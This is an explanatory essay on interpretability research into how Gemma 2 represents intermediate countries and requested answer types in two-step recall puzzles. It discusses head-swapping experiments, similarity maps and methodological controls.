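These experiments support the idea that the vector's direction matters, because making the vector longer strengthens the donor's country relative to what the rest of the model supplies. But a head may never produce a vector twice its usual length in an ordinary run, so the results at a factor of 1 are a better guide to what the heads normally do. The results at higher factors mainly show what later layers can do with the information.

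The same experiment on the MLPs had much weaker effects. With university-and-calling-code donors and city-and-capital recipients, only MLPs after layer 24 had any effect, and Hong and colleagues conclude that they mainly process the type of answer and do little to produce the country. This is consistent with heads supplying the country and later components turning it into an answer. However, a score based on the type-corrected answer would miss an MLP that had already completed this conversion, because its output in the donor run would favour "81" and transplanting it would give no particular advantage to "Tokyo".

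### Companies instead of countries

To check that the heads weren't specific to geography, Hong and colleagues built a smaller set of puzzles about 36 well-known companies. The company is the intermediate entity, the source is a product or a founder, and the answer is a product, a founder or the headquarters city. They removed products whose names included the company's name and left out companies with mostly such products, such as Visa and HSBC.

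With 16 in-context examples, the model's accuracy was 73.5% on product-to-founder questions, 80.7% on product-to-headquarters questions and 88.6% on founder-to-headquarters questions. Some of the errors may come from the questions. For example, Gatorade seldom appears beside the name of its owner, PepsiCo, and people may confuse an entertainment company's founder with the director of a famous product. For companies with several headquarters, only the best-known city counted as correct, which was sometimes a former headquarters. The true accuracy is therefore probably a little higher.

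A donor might end with Bill Gates and ask for a product, while the recipient ends with the iPhone and asks for a headquarters. The recipient's own answer is "Cupertino". If the swapped heads carry the company, Microsoft, the type-corrected answer is "Redmond". Hong and colleagues ran swaps of this kind and also paired product-to-founder donors with founder-to-headquarters recipients. The type-corrected answer again rose after the swap, although the effects were somewhat weaker than for countries.

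These experiments used six pairs of heads at once, or 0.8% of the model's heads: one pair in layer 22, two in layer 24, two in layer 28 and one in layer 35. They include both pairs from the geography puzzles, which suggests that those heads carry intermediate entities in general, not just countries. But individual pairs separated companies less clearly than countries. The additional pairs may mean that the model distributes the computation over more heads when the facts are more obscure.

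The choice of types in both company experiments allows another explanation, because the donor asks for the same type of entity that the recipient starts from. If the swapped heads carried the donor's finished answer, "Windows", and not Microsoft, the remaining layers might still turn it into "Redmond", since the recipient's examples show how to get from a product to a headquarters. The later layers would have to do the whole two-step recall again, which seems unlikely after layer 35 but less so after layer 22. The geography puzzles are less open to this explanation because none of them starts from a capital or a calling code.

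### Does the donor already contain the answer?

Because countries and their capitals are strongly associated, the model may represent "Tokyo" whenever it processes a Japanese university, even if the prompt asks for a calling code. The swap would then insert "Tokyo" itself, already the type of answer requested in the receiving prompt, and its success would not be evidence of a separate representation of Japan.

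Hong and colleagues raise this objection themselves and test it by measuring the model's confidence in answers of the wrong type. For a capital prompt that ends with Shanghai, for instance, they compared its confidence in "Beijing" with its confidence in China's calling code. The model was clearly more confident in the right type across the different kinds of puzzle, and its confidence in the wrong type was trivial. They conclude that the donor run doesn't supply the type-corrected answer directly.

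This rules out the version of the objection in which the donor prompt already makes "Tokyo" a likely output, but not a version about the heads themselves. The test measures the whole model's output after layer 46, while the transplant takes a vector from layer 24. The heads could write both "Japan" and "Tokyo" at the last token, and later layers that respond to the calling-code examples could then suppress "Tokyo". The final confidence in "Tokyo" would be close to zero, as the test found. In a capital prompt, nothing would suppress "Tokyo", so the transplanted vector would make it more likely, as was also observed.

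The head in GPT-2 small that Lv and colleagues found turning some countries into capitals by itself is a precedent.

One test of this would be to convert the output of the layer 24 heads directly into scores for words, without running the later layers, and see whether "Tokyo" scores highly in calling-code prompts. This could miss information in a form the model's final step can't read. A more convincing test would remove the part of the vector that favours "Tokyo" before the transplant. If the model still moved to "Tokyo", the later layers would have to be deriving it from the country.

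The transfers in the opposite direction are partial evidence against the leak explanation. When the donor asks for a capital and the recipient asks for a calling code, the type-corrected answer is "81". Leaks could explain both sets of results only if the heads carried "Tokyo" in prompts about calling codes and "81" in prompts about capitals. The second is harder to believe because a calling code is a much less obvious association than a capital, although the problem with first digits weakens this evidence.

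The heads could instead carry a bundle of facts about Japan, from which later layers select one. But a bundle that includes the capital, the calling code and much else, and that is the same whichever fact the prompt requests, is close to a representation of Japan. Under both explanations, the heads would then carry the country separately from the requested type of answer. The remaining difference would be whether later layers look up the capital or select it from facts the heads already supply.

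The heads might also carry information from an earlier step than the country, such as the donor's source entity, "EPFL". If they copied it to the last token, later layers could work out Switzerland and then Bern. Using different kinds of source entity in the donor and recipient makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it, because later layers may be able to identify a university's country even in a prompt about cities. Excluding it requires evidence that the heads produce similar vectors for different sources in the same country. Hong and colleagues looked for this evidence by comparing the outputs directly.

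### Changes in the conference version

The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version calls the puzzles "transitive reasoning tasks" and keeps the conclusion that the model combines concepts step by step. It omits the 2025 abstract's sentence about evidence for "highly localized structures in the model". According to an unsigned summary on the website Paper Notes, the conference version still attributes the effect to a small set of heads, reports the same 73% and 40% figures, and uses the same two Gemma 2 models (27 billion and 2 billion parameters).

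According to the Paper Notes summary, Hong and colleagues also inserted the learned concept vectors while the model was writing open-ended text instead of solving puzzles. The text shifted towards the chosen country or other entity and remained fluent. The summary describes this as a small-scale test without a comprehensive quantitative evaluation.

If the result holds at a larger scale, it would show that the vectors don't depend on the puzzle format. It would be weaker evidence against the objection about leaks, because a vector that carried "Tokyo" along with other words associated with Japan would also steer ordinary text towards Japan. The transfers between capitals and calling codes are better evidence against that objection, since they require the same heads to support two unrelated answers about one country.

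## Changing only the type of answer requested

To find the heads that carry the request for a capital, Hong and colleagues ran a second search in Gemma-2-27B with a different kind of donor prompt. The donor and recipient contain the same source entities in the same order, including the one in the query, and differ only in the example answers. A recipient about landmarks might be "Uluru, Canberra. The Eiffel Tower, Paris. The Colosseum," and its donor would be "Uluru, 61. The Eiffel Tower, 33. The Colosseum,". The right answers are "Rome" for the recipient and "39" for the donor. Moving an output-concept head's output from the donor run to the recipient run should push the model from "Rome" towards "39".

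Both prompts are about Italy, so the type-corrected answer would be "Rome" again and can't measure this effect. The useful comparison is between the recipient's own answer, $T(B,C)$, and the donor's, $T(B,C')$.

### Why the country drops out

As a simplification, suppose that a head's output at the last token is a sum of three parts:

$$a(B,C) = u(B) + v(C) + w(B,C)$$

Here $u$ depends only on the country, $v$ depends only on the output concept, and $w$ depends on the combination, as a finished answer like "Rome" would. Swapping the head between the two prompts changes its output by

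$$a(B,C') - a(B,C) = \left[v(C') - v(C)\right] + \left[w(B,C') - w(B,C)\right]$$

The country part, $u(B)$, cancels. A pure intermediate-entity head writes nearly the same vector in both runs, so swapping its output between them has almost no effect, however much the model relies on that head.

Swapping the pair (24,30;31) between two prompts about the Colosseum is a good check on whether the pair also carries some of the request for a calling code. Both prompts involve the same country, so if the swap makes "39" more likely, the pair must carry something besides the country.

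The finished answer doesn't cancel, though, so a head that already encodes "39" would also score well. This is a concern because Hong and colleagues found their heads mostly in the deeper layers, where finished answers are most likely to appear.

The depth of these heads fits the idea that the model first determines the country and then applies the output concept to it. But swapping one pair of heads at a time tends to give higher scores to late layers. After a swap in an early layer, many later heads still process the recipient's examples and can pick up "capital" from them again, while few heads remain to do this after a late swap. Early heads might therefore carry information about the requested output type and still score poorly.

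Geva and colleagues found the opposite order in their one-step prompts, where information about the relation reached the last position before information about the subject did. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Their prompts stated the relation in words, and they blocked attention over several layers at once, which left later heads less able to compensate.

### The selection problem

As of June 2025, Hong and colleagues had run this search on only one combination, moving activations from landmark-and-calling-code prompts into landmark-and-capital prompts. They say they lacked the time and computing resources to cover the rest. Three kinds of source and two directions make six possible searches of this type, so it is uncertain whether the same heads would rank highest with universities in place of landmarks, or with a capital prompt as the donor.

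After picking the heads with the largest effects, they compared the heads' outputs across prompts. Outputs from capital prompts resembled one another, as did outputs from calling-code prompts. The selection almost guarantees this result, because a head that wrote the same vector for both types would have had no effect when swapped and would not have been picked. The similarity comparison is therefore not independent evidence that these heads respond to the type of answer.

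The search that selected the heads used only landmarks, but the comparison also included cities and universities. The heads were mostly insensitive to the kind of source, so their response to the answer type isn't limited to landmarks.

More importantly, the heads' outputs hardly varied with the country. Donor and recipient always shared a country in the search, so the search neither favoured nor penalised heads that depended on the country. It could have selected a head that carried a finished answer, and that head's outputs for Italy and Spain should then have differed. Because the selection didn't guarantee this result, it is the best evidence that the heads carry the output concept by itself.

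The choice of countries somewhat weakens this comparison. Hong and colleagues compared Italy with Spain, whose calling codes, 39 and 34, begin with the same token, "3". In calling-code prompts, a head that wrote the finished next token would therefore produce the same output for both countries, as would an output-concept head. The two kinds of head would differ only in the capital prompts, because "Rome" and "Madrid" begin with different tokens. Replacing Italy with Japan (81) would have made both sets of prompts informative.

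Similar outputs also don't prove that a head has no influence on the country. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026), a study of learned features, found that steering one feature often affected many concepts, even when features barely interacted. It concludes that correlational measures aren't enough to establish that steering is selective. The equivalent test for heads is to swap the output-concept heads between two capital prompts about different countries. If the model keeps answering "Rome" when the donor prompt is about Spain, and "Madrid" becomes only slightly more likely, the heads are selective in their effects as well as in their outputs. This test also measures $e_B$ for the output-concept heads, which a double dissociation requires.

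### Digits or calling codes?

Because calling codes are digits and capitals are names, a head that registered only whether the next token should be a digit could produce every result described so far. It would have a large effect in the search, and its outputs would form one group for capitals and another for calling codes, with no difference between Italy and Spain. The paper's control prompts with shuffled answers don't rule out this explanation, because shuffled capitals are still names.

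Showing that the model answers "39" after the swap would not help either. If other heads supply Italy and the swapped head supplies a preference for digits, Italy's calling code may be the most likely number in that context, particularly after a series of landmarks.

A better test would change the meaning of the answers and keep their format. Capital against largest city is one possibility. The recipient could be "Uluru, Canberra. Christ the Redeemer, Brasília. Niagara Falls," and the donor "Uluru, Sydney. Christ the Redeemer, São Paulo. Niagara Falls,". The answers are "Ottawa" and "Toronto", which are both names of Canadian cities. The opposite test would keep the meaning and change the format, by writing the calling codes as words in one prompt and as digits in the other. The two explanations make different predictions:

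| Answers in donor and recipient | What differs | Effect if the head tracks format | Effect if the head tracks the output concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling code in digits, capital | Meaning and format | Large | Large |
| Largest city, capital | Meaning | Little or none | Large |
| Calling code in words, calling code in digits | Format | Large | Little or none |

A head could also fall between these extremes, with a moderate effect in both of the new tests.

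The city comparison works only for countries whose capital isn't their largest city, such as Turkey, Nigeria, Vietnam and New Zealand, which rules out France and Japan. In these countries the largest city is also often better known than the capital, so a head might respond to fame instead of the requested output type. Comparing currency with language would avoid that problem, but each country would need its own currency and its own language, since "euro" and "Spanish" fit many countries. The answers would also need consistent capitalisation, because "Japanese" is normally capitalised in English and "yen" is not.

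The output-type-only swap would work the same way on the company puzzles that start from a product, giving a partial test without new data. The answers are names whether the puzzle asks for the founder or the headquarters city, so a digit detector could not distinguish them. People's names and city names still differ in form, but much less than names and numbers do.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors, which are compact representations of the task that a model infers from examples. They compared vectors for the same concept across question formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice. Vectors from different formats were nearly perpendicular, even though they affected how well the model performed the task. So a vector can affect a model's answers and still depend heavily on how the prompt presents the question.

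Opiełka and colleagues also found what they call concept vectors, which also consist of attention head outputs but are more stable across formats. One model can therefore contain both kinds of representation. Their experiment doesn't show which kind the heads in Gemma 2 produce, because it varies the format of the question, while the difference between digits and names is in the answer.

### The MLPs at the last position

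Hong and colleagues based their conclusion about the MLPs on a comparison of outputs. The MLPs with the largest effects in the search for intermediate-entity components had outputs at the last token that varied mainly with the output type and very little with the country.

Selection is less of a problem here because the search scored the type-corrected answer, which should have favoured MLPs that responded to the country. The MLPs with the largest effects still responded mostly to the answer type. Their effects were small, like that of the answer-type head in the earlier example with invented logits.

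However, the similarity comparison doesn't rule out that an MLP converts the country into its capital, as Lv and colleagues think one does in GPT-2 small. An MLP with that job would write something like "Rome" for Italy and "Madrid" for Spain, and those two vectors would have a lot in common because both stand for capitals. Suppose the shared part has length 3 and each country's own part has length 1, with all the parts perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity between the two outputs is then

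$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 1^2} = 0.9$$

The outputs would look almost identical, but the small differences between them determine which capital the model prints. To check, a researcher could subtract the average output for all capital prompts from each capital prompt's output and see whether the remainders group by country. The same calculation would also be useful for the output-concept heads.

The MLP result has the same problem with digits, because an MLP late in the network that helps choose between names and numbers would show the same pattern as one that represents "capital".

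### Function vectors and task vectors

Before the work on two-step puzzles, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd and colleagues, 2024) studied how models represent simpler in-context tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a word's antonym. Hong and colleagues describe this research as finding internal patterns that capture the relation between a task's inputs and outputs and causally affect the answer.

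An output concept is narrower than a function, which also depends on the kind of source. The function in a landmark puzzle maps a landmark to the capital of its country, while the function in a university puzzle starts from a university. A head that carried the whole function might produce different outputs for the two puzzles. The output-concept heads were mostly insensitive to the kind of source, which suggests that they carry only the type of answer requested.

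That last part could still be a function, because the step from a country to its capital is the same whether the puzzle starts from a landmark or a university. Distinguishing this relation from the category "capital" alone requires examples that contain capitals but no consistent relation, such as the prompts with shuffled answers.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which find relevant tokens earlier in the prompt and copy them. They tested 12 language models, including Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They ablated each kind of head and found that the models' ability to learn from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads. The two kinds of head were distinct but correlated.

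In the output-type-only swap, a head that copies answers can be mistaken for one that represents an output concept. A head that copied "61" or "33" from the donor's examples would also make digits more likely in the recipient run. To rule this out, one can change the examples while keeping the requested type. A head that copies particular answers will then change its output, unlike one that represents "calling code".

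The same paper by Hong and colleagues also describes a much simpler case, a transformer with two layers and one head per layer trained to add a hidden number, $k$, to its input. Given "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," the model has to infer that $k$ is 4 and answer "6". In a comparison of two values of $k$, with 200 sequences for each, the second attention layer's outputs at the last token formed a separate group for each value. Format can't explain this separation, because every answer is a number whatever the value of $k$. Probes located the answer itself in the MLP that follows.

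They then averaged the attention outputs for each value of $k$ to get a task vector. With 4, 8 or 16 possible values, these vectors lay almost exactly on a line, in numerical order, and one direction accounted for more than 99.9% of their variance. Inserting a mixture of the vectors for the smallest and largest values made the model add a number in between. With $\beta$ as the share of the largest value's vector, the mixture and its predicted effect are

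$$(1-\beta)\,t_{\min} + \beta\,t_{\max} \quad\rightarrow\quad (1-\beta)\,k_{\min} + \beta\,k_{\max}$$

The intended answer was among the model's top three in nearly every case. This is stronger evidence than the probes provide, because it shows that later computation uses the vector.

So an attention layer can carry what a task requires separately from the answer's format, while an MLP produces the answer. But this small model learned only addition, and its task has no intermediate entity. The model is an example of the mechanism that Hong and colleagues propose for Gemma 2, but only weak evidence that Gemma 2 uses it.

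### Answer types during training

Models may learn which answers suit a question before they learn which one is correct. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows this in a toy model with 16 subjects and 4 relations. At first, the model spread its predictions almost evenly over all answers. Its loss then plateaued at $\log 8$, the value for guessing evenly among the eight answers that fit the relation, before falling to zero. The paper calls a similar stage in a single attention head "hallucination", because the head gives answers of the right type that are wrong for the subject.

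The answers in this model are abstract tokens, with no digits or letters to distinguish the types. The model must therefore have learned which answers belong together from the relation alone. Unlike the geography puzzles, the toy task includes the relation in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer it from examples.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads" in full-sized models, which attend to the words that state the relation and promote many answers of the matching type. In *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues tracked a related category, "relation-answer" heads, through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads. They used 40 training snapshots and the finished model, with prompts for ten relations, such as "The headquarters of Zillow are in the city of".

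They traced each output token back through the network and kept only the components whose contributions exceeded a threshold, because swapping activations would have taken too much compute for so many snapshots. A head counts as a relation-answer head if it belongs to the traced routes for more than 10% of the answers to one relation, on average, and doesn't reach the same level for entity names or for the sentences as a whole. The number of such heads rose from 8 to 78 during training.

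All ten relations have words as answers, including the names of cities, people and sports, so the difference between digits and names can't explain why a head contributes to some relations and not others. This makes it a little more plausible that models have heads for particular kinds of answer.

But the label "relation-answer head" is much looser than "output-concept head". Each relation has only 12 to 20 facts, so a head can pass the threshold by contributing to two or three answers. The label also depends on when a head contributes, regardless of what it writes. A head that copied "Canada" to the last position in questions about capitals, and did little elsewhere, could qualify as a relation-answer head, even though it would be closer to an intermediate-entity head in the terms used for Gemma 2.

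Hakimi and colleagues found a similar shift in the MLPs. Most of OLMo's 32 MLPs began as general components, and many took on relation-answer roles around the time accuracy passed 80%. This is broadly consistent with the MLPs in Gemma 2 that respond to the type of answer. The comparison is rough because the threshold for MLPs was 90%, and a single label for a whole MLP may hide differences among its neurons.

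Heads changed roles more often than MLPs, especially in the early and late layers. The heads tied to individual facts changed most. Between the last intermediate snapshot (838 billion tokens) and the finished model (2,731 billion tokens), the overlap in this group was only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. Because the two are so far apart in training, this doesn't show that roles change quickly, but it does suggest that a list of specialised heads from one checkpoint may be a poor guide to a later checkpoint of the same model.

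## Similarity of head outputs and the negative controls

Hong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of the outputs of heads 30 and 31 in layer 24 across many prompts to find out whether the heads carry the country or only copy the source entity's name. If they carry the country, their outputs for Florence and the Colosseum should be nearly the same vector, because both are in Italy.

### Reading a similarity map

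The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The vectors $u = (3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ both have length 5. Their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so their similarity is 24/(5×5), or 0.96. The dot product of $u$ and $(-4,3)$ is 0, so their similarity is also 0. The similarity of $u$ and $(6,8)$ is exactly 1, although $(6,8)$ is twice as long.

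The effect of a swap depends on the length of the vectors, which cosine similarity doesn't measure, so two outputs can have a similarity of 1 and still be too short to affect the answer. Doubling the length of the donor's vector made some of the swaps in Gemma 2 work better.

A similarity map is a grid with one row and one column for each prompt. The colour of a cell shows how similar the head's outputs are for the row's prompt and the column's prompt. Researchers sort the prompts so that related ones are next to each other, and a group of similar outputs then appears as a square block. Different kinds of head should produce different maps, assuming the prompts have different source entities:

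| What the head carries | Same country and output type | Same country, different output type | Different country, same output type | Different country and output type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate entity | High | High | Low | Low |
| Output concept | High | Low | High | Low |
| Finished answer | High | Low | Low to moderate | Low |
| Name of the source entity | Low | Low | Low | Low |

### The maps for the two kinds of head

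Hong and colleagues made their map for the layer 24 pair from 120 prompts. They sampled 10 prompts for each of the 12 combinations of two countries (Italy and Spain), three kinds of source entity and two output types. They fixed the country only for the query and drew the in-context examples from random countries, so the examples in two Italian prompts were no more alike than those in an Italian and a Spanish prompt.

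The outputs formed one group for Italy and another for Spain, whatever the source and output types. The most informative comparison is between the 1,200 pairs of prompts that share a country but differ in both source type and output type, and the 600 pairs that share both types but differ in country. A head that responded mainly to the form of the puzzle would give more similar outputs in the 600 pairs. The map shows more similar outputs in the 1,200 pairs, as expected of an intermediate-entity head.

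This is good evidence against the idea that the heads copy names, since an Italian university and an Italian landmark seldom share a name. It is also evidence against the idea that they output a finished answer. The calling codes of Italy and Spain begin with the same digit, which weakened the comparison for the output-concept heads but strengthens this one, because the layer 24 pair separated the two countries even in calling-code prompts.

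Two countries are too few to show that the heads respond to countries in general. Italian and Spanish cities and universities often have names in their country's language, so a head that tracked the language of the name could produce much the same map. The methods tested on the RAVEL benchmark also failed to separate a city's country from its language. Adding Colombia would help, because it shares a language with Spain but has a different capital (Bogotá) and calling code (57). If the heads represent the country, Spain and Colombia should form separate groups.

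The output-concept heads had the opposite pattern, with outputs that grouped by output type and hardly varied with the country. Selection affects both maps. The search for intermediate-entity heads favoured heads that respond to the country, but it didn't guarantee that their outputs would vary so little with the output type. Together, the maps show a crossover only in the heads' outputs, and a double dissociation also requires a crossover in how the heads affect the answer.

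### Directions that all the outputs share

As with the MLPs, a large component shared by all the vectors can hide their differences. Subtracting the average vector (mean-centring) makes these differences visible. For example, if a head writes $(10,1)$ for Italy and $(10,-1)$ for Spain, the cosine similarity is 0.98 before centring. After centring, the vectors become $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which point in opposite directions.

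David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, report an extreme case of raw similarities hiding structure. They told language models that the days of the week come in a new order, for instance with Monday straight after Wednesday, and examined the models' internal vectors for the days. In Gemma-31B, the average similarity was 0.986 between days that were neighbours in the new order and 0.979 between days that are normally neighbours, so a map of the raw values would have shown almost no difference. After centring, the distances between the days had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the distances in the new order and −0.03 with those in the normal order.

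This doesn't seem to be a serious problem for the layer 24 pair. Hong and colleagues report that the similarity between outputs for different countries fell towards 0.2 as they added examples. If each output is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to its country, with the country parts perpendicular to one another, a similarity of 0.2 means the shared part makes up only a fifth of the squared length.

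The problem affects the output-concept heads more, because the claim about them is that they produce nearly the same output for Italy and Spain. The weekday vectors show that vectors with a similarity of 0.98 can still differ in a systematic way that the model uses.

Centring can create its own problems. When Robbani centred the vectors for demographic groups in Mistral-7B, their correlation with real survey answers rose from 0.185 to 0.301 across all groups. But it fell within each of the three types of group he checked, including from 0.455 to 0.375 for groups defined by age and party. The overall gain came from differences in scale between the types. Centring also goes wrong if a researcher first averages the outputs for each country and has only two countries, because the two centred averages always point in exactly opposite directions, however small the original difference was.

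### Similarity with few examples

The number of in-context examples affects similarity and the results of swaps differently. With more examples, outputs for the same country became more alike and outputs for different countries less alike. But the countries were already noticeably separate with very few examples, when swaps had little effect. In the transfer from university-and-calling-code prompts to city-and-capital prompts, the type-corrected answer ranked around 1,000th or lower in about 30% of cases when the prompts had two examples. With 20 examples, it ranked around 10th or lower in the same share of cases.

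The heads seem to write something about the country before the model makes much use of it in the answer. Hong and colleagues think the model hasn't yet learned to use this part of the computation from so few examples. That is plausible, since two examples may not establish that the puzzle is about countries and capitals. If the recipient run has no clear request for a capital, nothing would lead later layers to turn "Japan" into "Tokyo", even if the swap delivers Japan.

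In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, similarity and causal effects were weaker. Its accuracy with 20 examples ranged from 23% to 72% across the six types of geography puzzle. Its two strongest pairs of heads, in layers 15 and 22, separated Italy from Spain only noisily, and swapping them had much less effect than swapping the best pairs in the large model. This fits the idea that a clear representation of the country helps the model answer, but the two models differ in many other ways.

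### Prompts with shuffled answers

A head that responds to "capital" might carry the category of answer, or it might carry a rule that the examples demonstrate, such as going from a landmark to the capital of its country. Hong and colleagues used a negative control to separate these possibilities. It starts from an ordinary prompt:

"Uluru, Canberra. The Eiffel Tower, Paris. Mount Fuji, Tokyo. The Colosseum,"

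The next step is to keep the source entities in place and randomly permute the answers among the examples:

"Uluru, Tokyo. The Eiffel Tower, Canberra. Mount Fuji, Paris. The Colosseum,"

In the shuffled prompts, every answer is still a capital, so the examples still suggest that a capital should come next, but they no longer show a rule that connects a landmark to its answer. Shuffling the calling-code prompts in the same way gives four groups of prompts, with an intact and a shuffled version for both capitals and calling codes. A head's outputs should differ between intact and shuffled prompts if it carries a rule learned from the examples, and should be similar if it carries only the category.

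The output-concept heads produced very similar outputs for intact and shuffled prompts, as long as the output type was the same. These heads therefore don't depend on a correct mapping in the examples. A random permutation leaves one answer in its original place on average, but one correct pair out of 20 could hardly establish the rule.

However, this control is imperfect because it leaves the query intact. The shuffled prompt still ends with the Colosseum, so the model can still infer Italy and then its capital, Rome. It may even infer the usual relation between landmarks and capitals despite the wrong examples. The model's answers to the shuffled prompts would help test this. If "Rome" remains the top answer, the relation is still active somewhere in the model, and a head could be carrying it. That is much less likely if the model spreads its probability over many capitals.

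The shuffled prompts also contain the same answer tokens as the intact ones, so a head that copies answers from the examples could pass the test. The output-concept heads in Gemma 2 are mostly in the deeper layers, where copying is a realistic possibility. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, inserted 100 names into simple questions such as "who is my friend" and let the last token of the prompt attend to the name only within a short run of layers. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, this recovered the name only when the run was in the second half of the network, mainly around layer 20 and near the end.

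Changing the examples may not expose a copying head if it attends to many answers at once. Suppose the vector for each capital has a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. A head that attends equally to 20 capitals writes their average. The shared part keeps its length, but the individual parts mostly cancel out, leaving a length of only $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22. The outputs for two prompts with no capitals in common would then have a similarity of

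$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 1/20} \approx 0.994$$

Such a head would look like an output-concept head on every map described so far. It arguably is one, because an average of many capitals may represent "capital" well. Its attention weights would show whether it is averaging capitals, and prompts with only two or three examples would leave more of the individual capitals in its output.

The shuffled prompts show only what the heads write, so Hong and colleagues go too far in taking the similarity as further confirmation that the heads help produce the answer. A better test would be to insert a head's output from a shuffled calling-code prompt into an intact capital prompt. If "39" became more likely, the output type alone would be enough to influence the answer, although this would still not distinguish a calling code from any other number.

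Shuffling the answers would also be useful for the layer 24 pair. If these heads identify the country whenever the prompt mentions a place, their outputs should still group by country after the shuffling. If they do so only when the examples show that the country matters, the groups should become less distinct.

### Controls on the donor

Transplants need negative controls as well, because inserting any vector into a network can change its answer. The simplest control is to replace an activation with itself. Nothing should change, so any difference in the output points to a mistake in the code. Robbani included this check for the first three pairs of groups of each type in his experiments on survey answers. It won't catch every mistake. If the code both reads from and writes to head 29 instead of head 30, the output will still be unchanged.

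A more demanding control keeps the size of the change but destroys its content. In one of Robbani's experiments, transplanting head 16 of layer 11 between groups defined by race and religion moved the predicted answers away from the real answers of the donor's group. To test whether this was a side effect of disturbing the network, he randomly rearranged the donor vector's 128 dimensions, which preserves its length and all its values. The rearranged vector changed the model's output about twice as much as the real one but didn't move the answers consistently in either direction, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the consistent shift.

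David and Fomin ran a similar test with the reordered weekdays. They asked for the day after a given day and replaced that day's vector with that of another day, the donor. In Gemma-31B, the answer always became the day after the donor, in the order the prompt specified. With a random vector of the same length, this happened in 14% of cases, the chance rate for seven days. This result is clearer than Robbani's, but they replaced the full residual stream at the day's position instead of one head's output, which made a large effect easier to obtain.

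Neither control shows that the particular donor matters, which would require testing a donor with different content. Robbani also used vectors from two unrelated groups, which moved the answers in the same direction as the original donor, but more weakly and not significantly. The difference between the original and unrelated donors wasn't significant either ($p = 0.073$). The experiment therefore supports the claim that the donor has to represent some group, but not that it has to represent the right one. The equivalent test for the geography puzzles is to use a Canadian donor and check that "Ottawa" rises and "Tokyo" doesn't.

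The control prompts should have the same layout as the originals. In some of their runs, He and colleagues replaced names with unrelated words, which they expected to compete with the real name. But the model generally copied the name more successfully when the other layers could attend to the unrelated word than when they couldn't attend to that position. Having something to attend to there seems to help by itself, so a control prompt that leaves out the source entity changes more than the information about the country.

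### Controls on the position and the choice of heads

An inserted vector could also affect the answer from any position, in which case its effect would be weak evidence of what the head normally does at the last token. David and Fomin tested this by writing the donor day's vector one token away from the day it was supposed to replace. In Gemma-31B, this still changed the answer in the earliest layers, up to about 20% of the network's depth, but by 45% only inserting the vector at the correct position did. A position control can therefore fail in early layers for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis, because later layers can still retrieve the misplaced information. Layer 24 of Gemma-2-27B is just over halfway through the network, so a misplaced country should have less effect there, although the two models may differ.

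Even at the correct position, many heads might have a similar effect. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, compared the heads they identified with random ones. They studied questions such as whether a Chinese person, a Caucasian American, or either should give a talk on Feng Shui. In each model, they found two or three heads whose attention patterns depended on whether one of the people belonged to the associated culture. Blocking those heads' attention from that person to the cultural item reduced the influence of the cultural association on the answer by 12% to 23% in four instruction-tuned models.

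The negative controls for each of these models were 100 random selections of the same number of heads from the same layers, with the same attention blocked. None of the 400 selections had as large an effect as the identified heads. The average change was within 0.2% of zero, with a standard deviation of at most 1%, so the effect of the identified heads was far outside the random range.

This rules out the idea that any heads at that depth would have the same effect. But most random heads probably attend only weakly to the cultural item, and blocking such weak attention can't have much effect. A fairer comparison would use heads that attend to the item just as strongly but don't respond to the cultural association.

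Floro and Benedetto also blocked attention from the unrelated person to the item. This slightly increased the influence of the association, by 5% to 6% in the instruction-tuned models, which is good evidence that the effect depends on the associated identity and not just on disrupting attention. The increase may be a by-product of the method, which redistributes the blocked attention to the remaining tokens.

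Floro and Benedetto acknowledge a circularity in selecting heads for their ability to distinguish two kinds of prompt and then testing them on the same distinction. The random heads reduce this concern but don't remove it, since nobody selected those heads for anything. The results for the base models, which had no instruction tuning, are more independent. The heads found in the instruction-tuned versions also had an effect of 9% to 17% in the base versions, although the questions were the same.

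A control should also replace the same number of heads as the experiment. When Robbani replaced all 32 heads of layer 11 for groups defined by age and party, 59% of the predictions moved in the right direction, compared with 32% for his random-head control. But the control replaced only one head, so the difference may partly reflect the number of heads and not just the layer.

### Control tasks for probes

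Researchers who train probes on a head's output need a different kind of control, because a flexible probe can learn things that the head doesn't represent. Hewitt and Liang proposed one in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes that predicted grammatical categories, such as noun or verb, from the word vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no connection to grammar, so a probe can only predict them by memorising which word has which label.

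A probe's selectivity is the difference between its accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task. Popular probes had low selectivity, so their high accuracy on grammar was weak evidence about ELMo. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second layer, but much less selective.

The same idea works for countries. Suppose a dataset has 400 universities, ten in each of 40 countries. A researcher could randomly divide them into 40 invented countries of ten universities each, then train one probe to predict the real country from a head's output and another to predict the invented one. Both probes would be tested on new prompts that contain the same universities. If accuracy is 95% for the real countries and 90% for the invented ones, the head's output identifies individual universities, and the first probe may have learned in training which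 country each university belongs to, instead of reading the country from the output.

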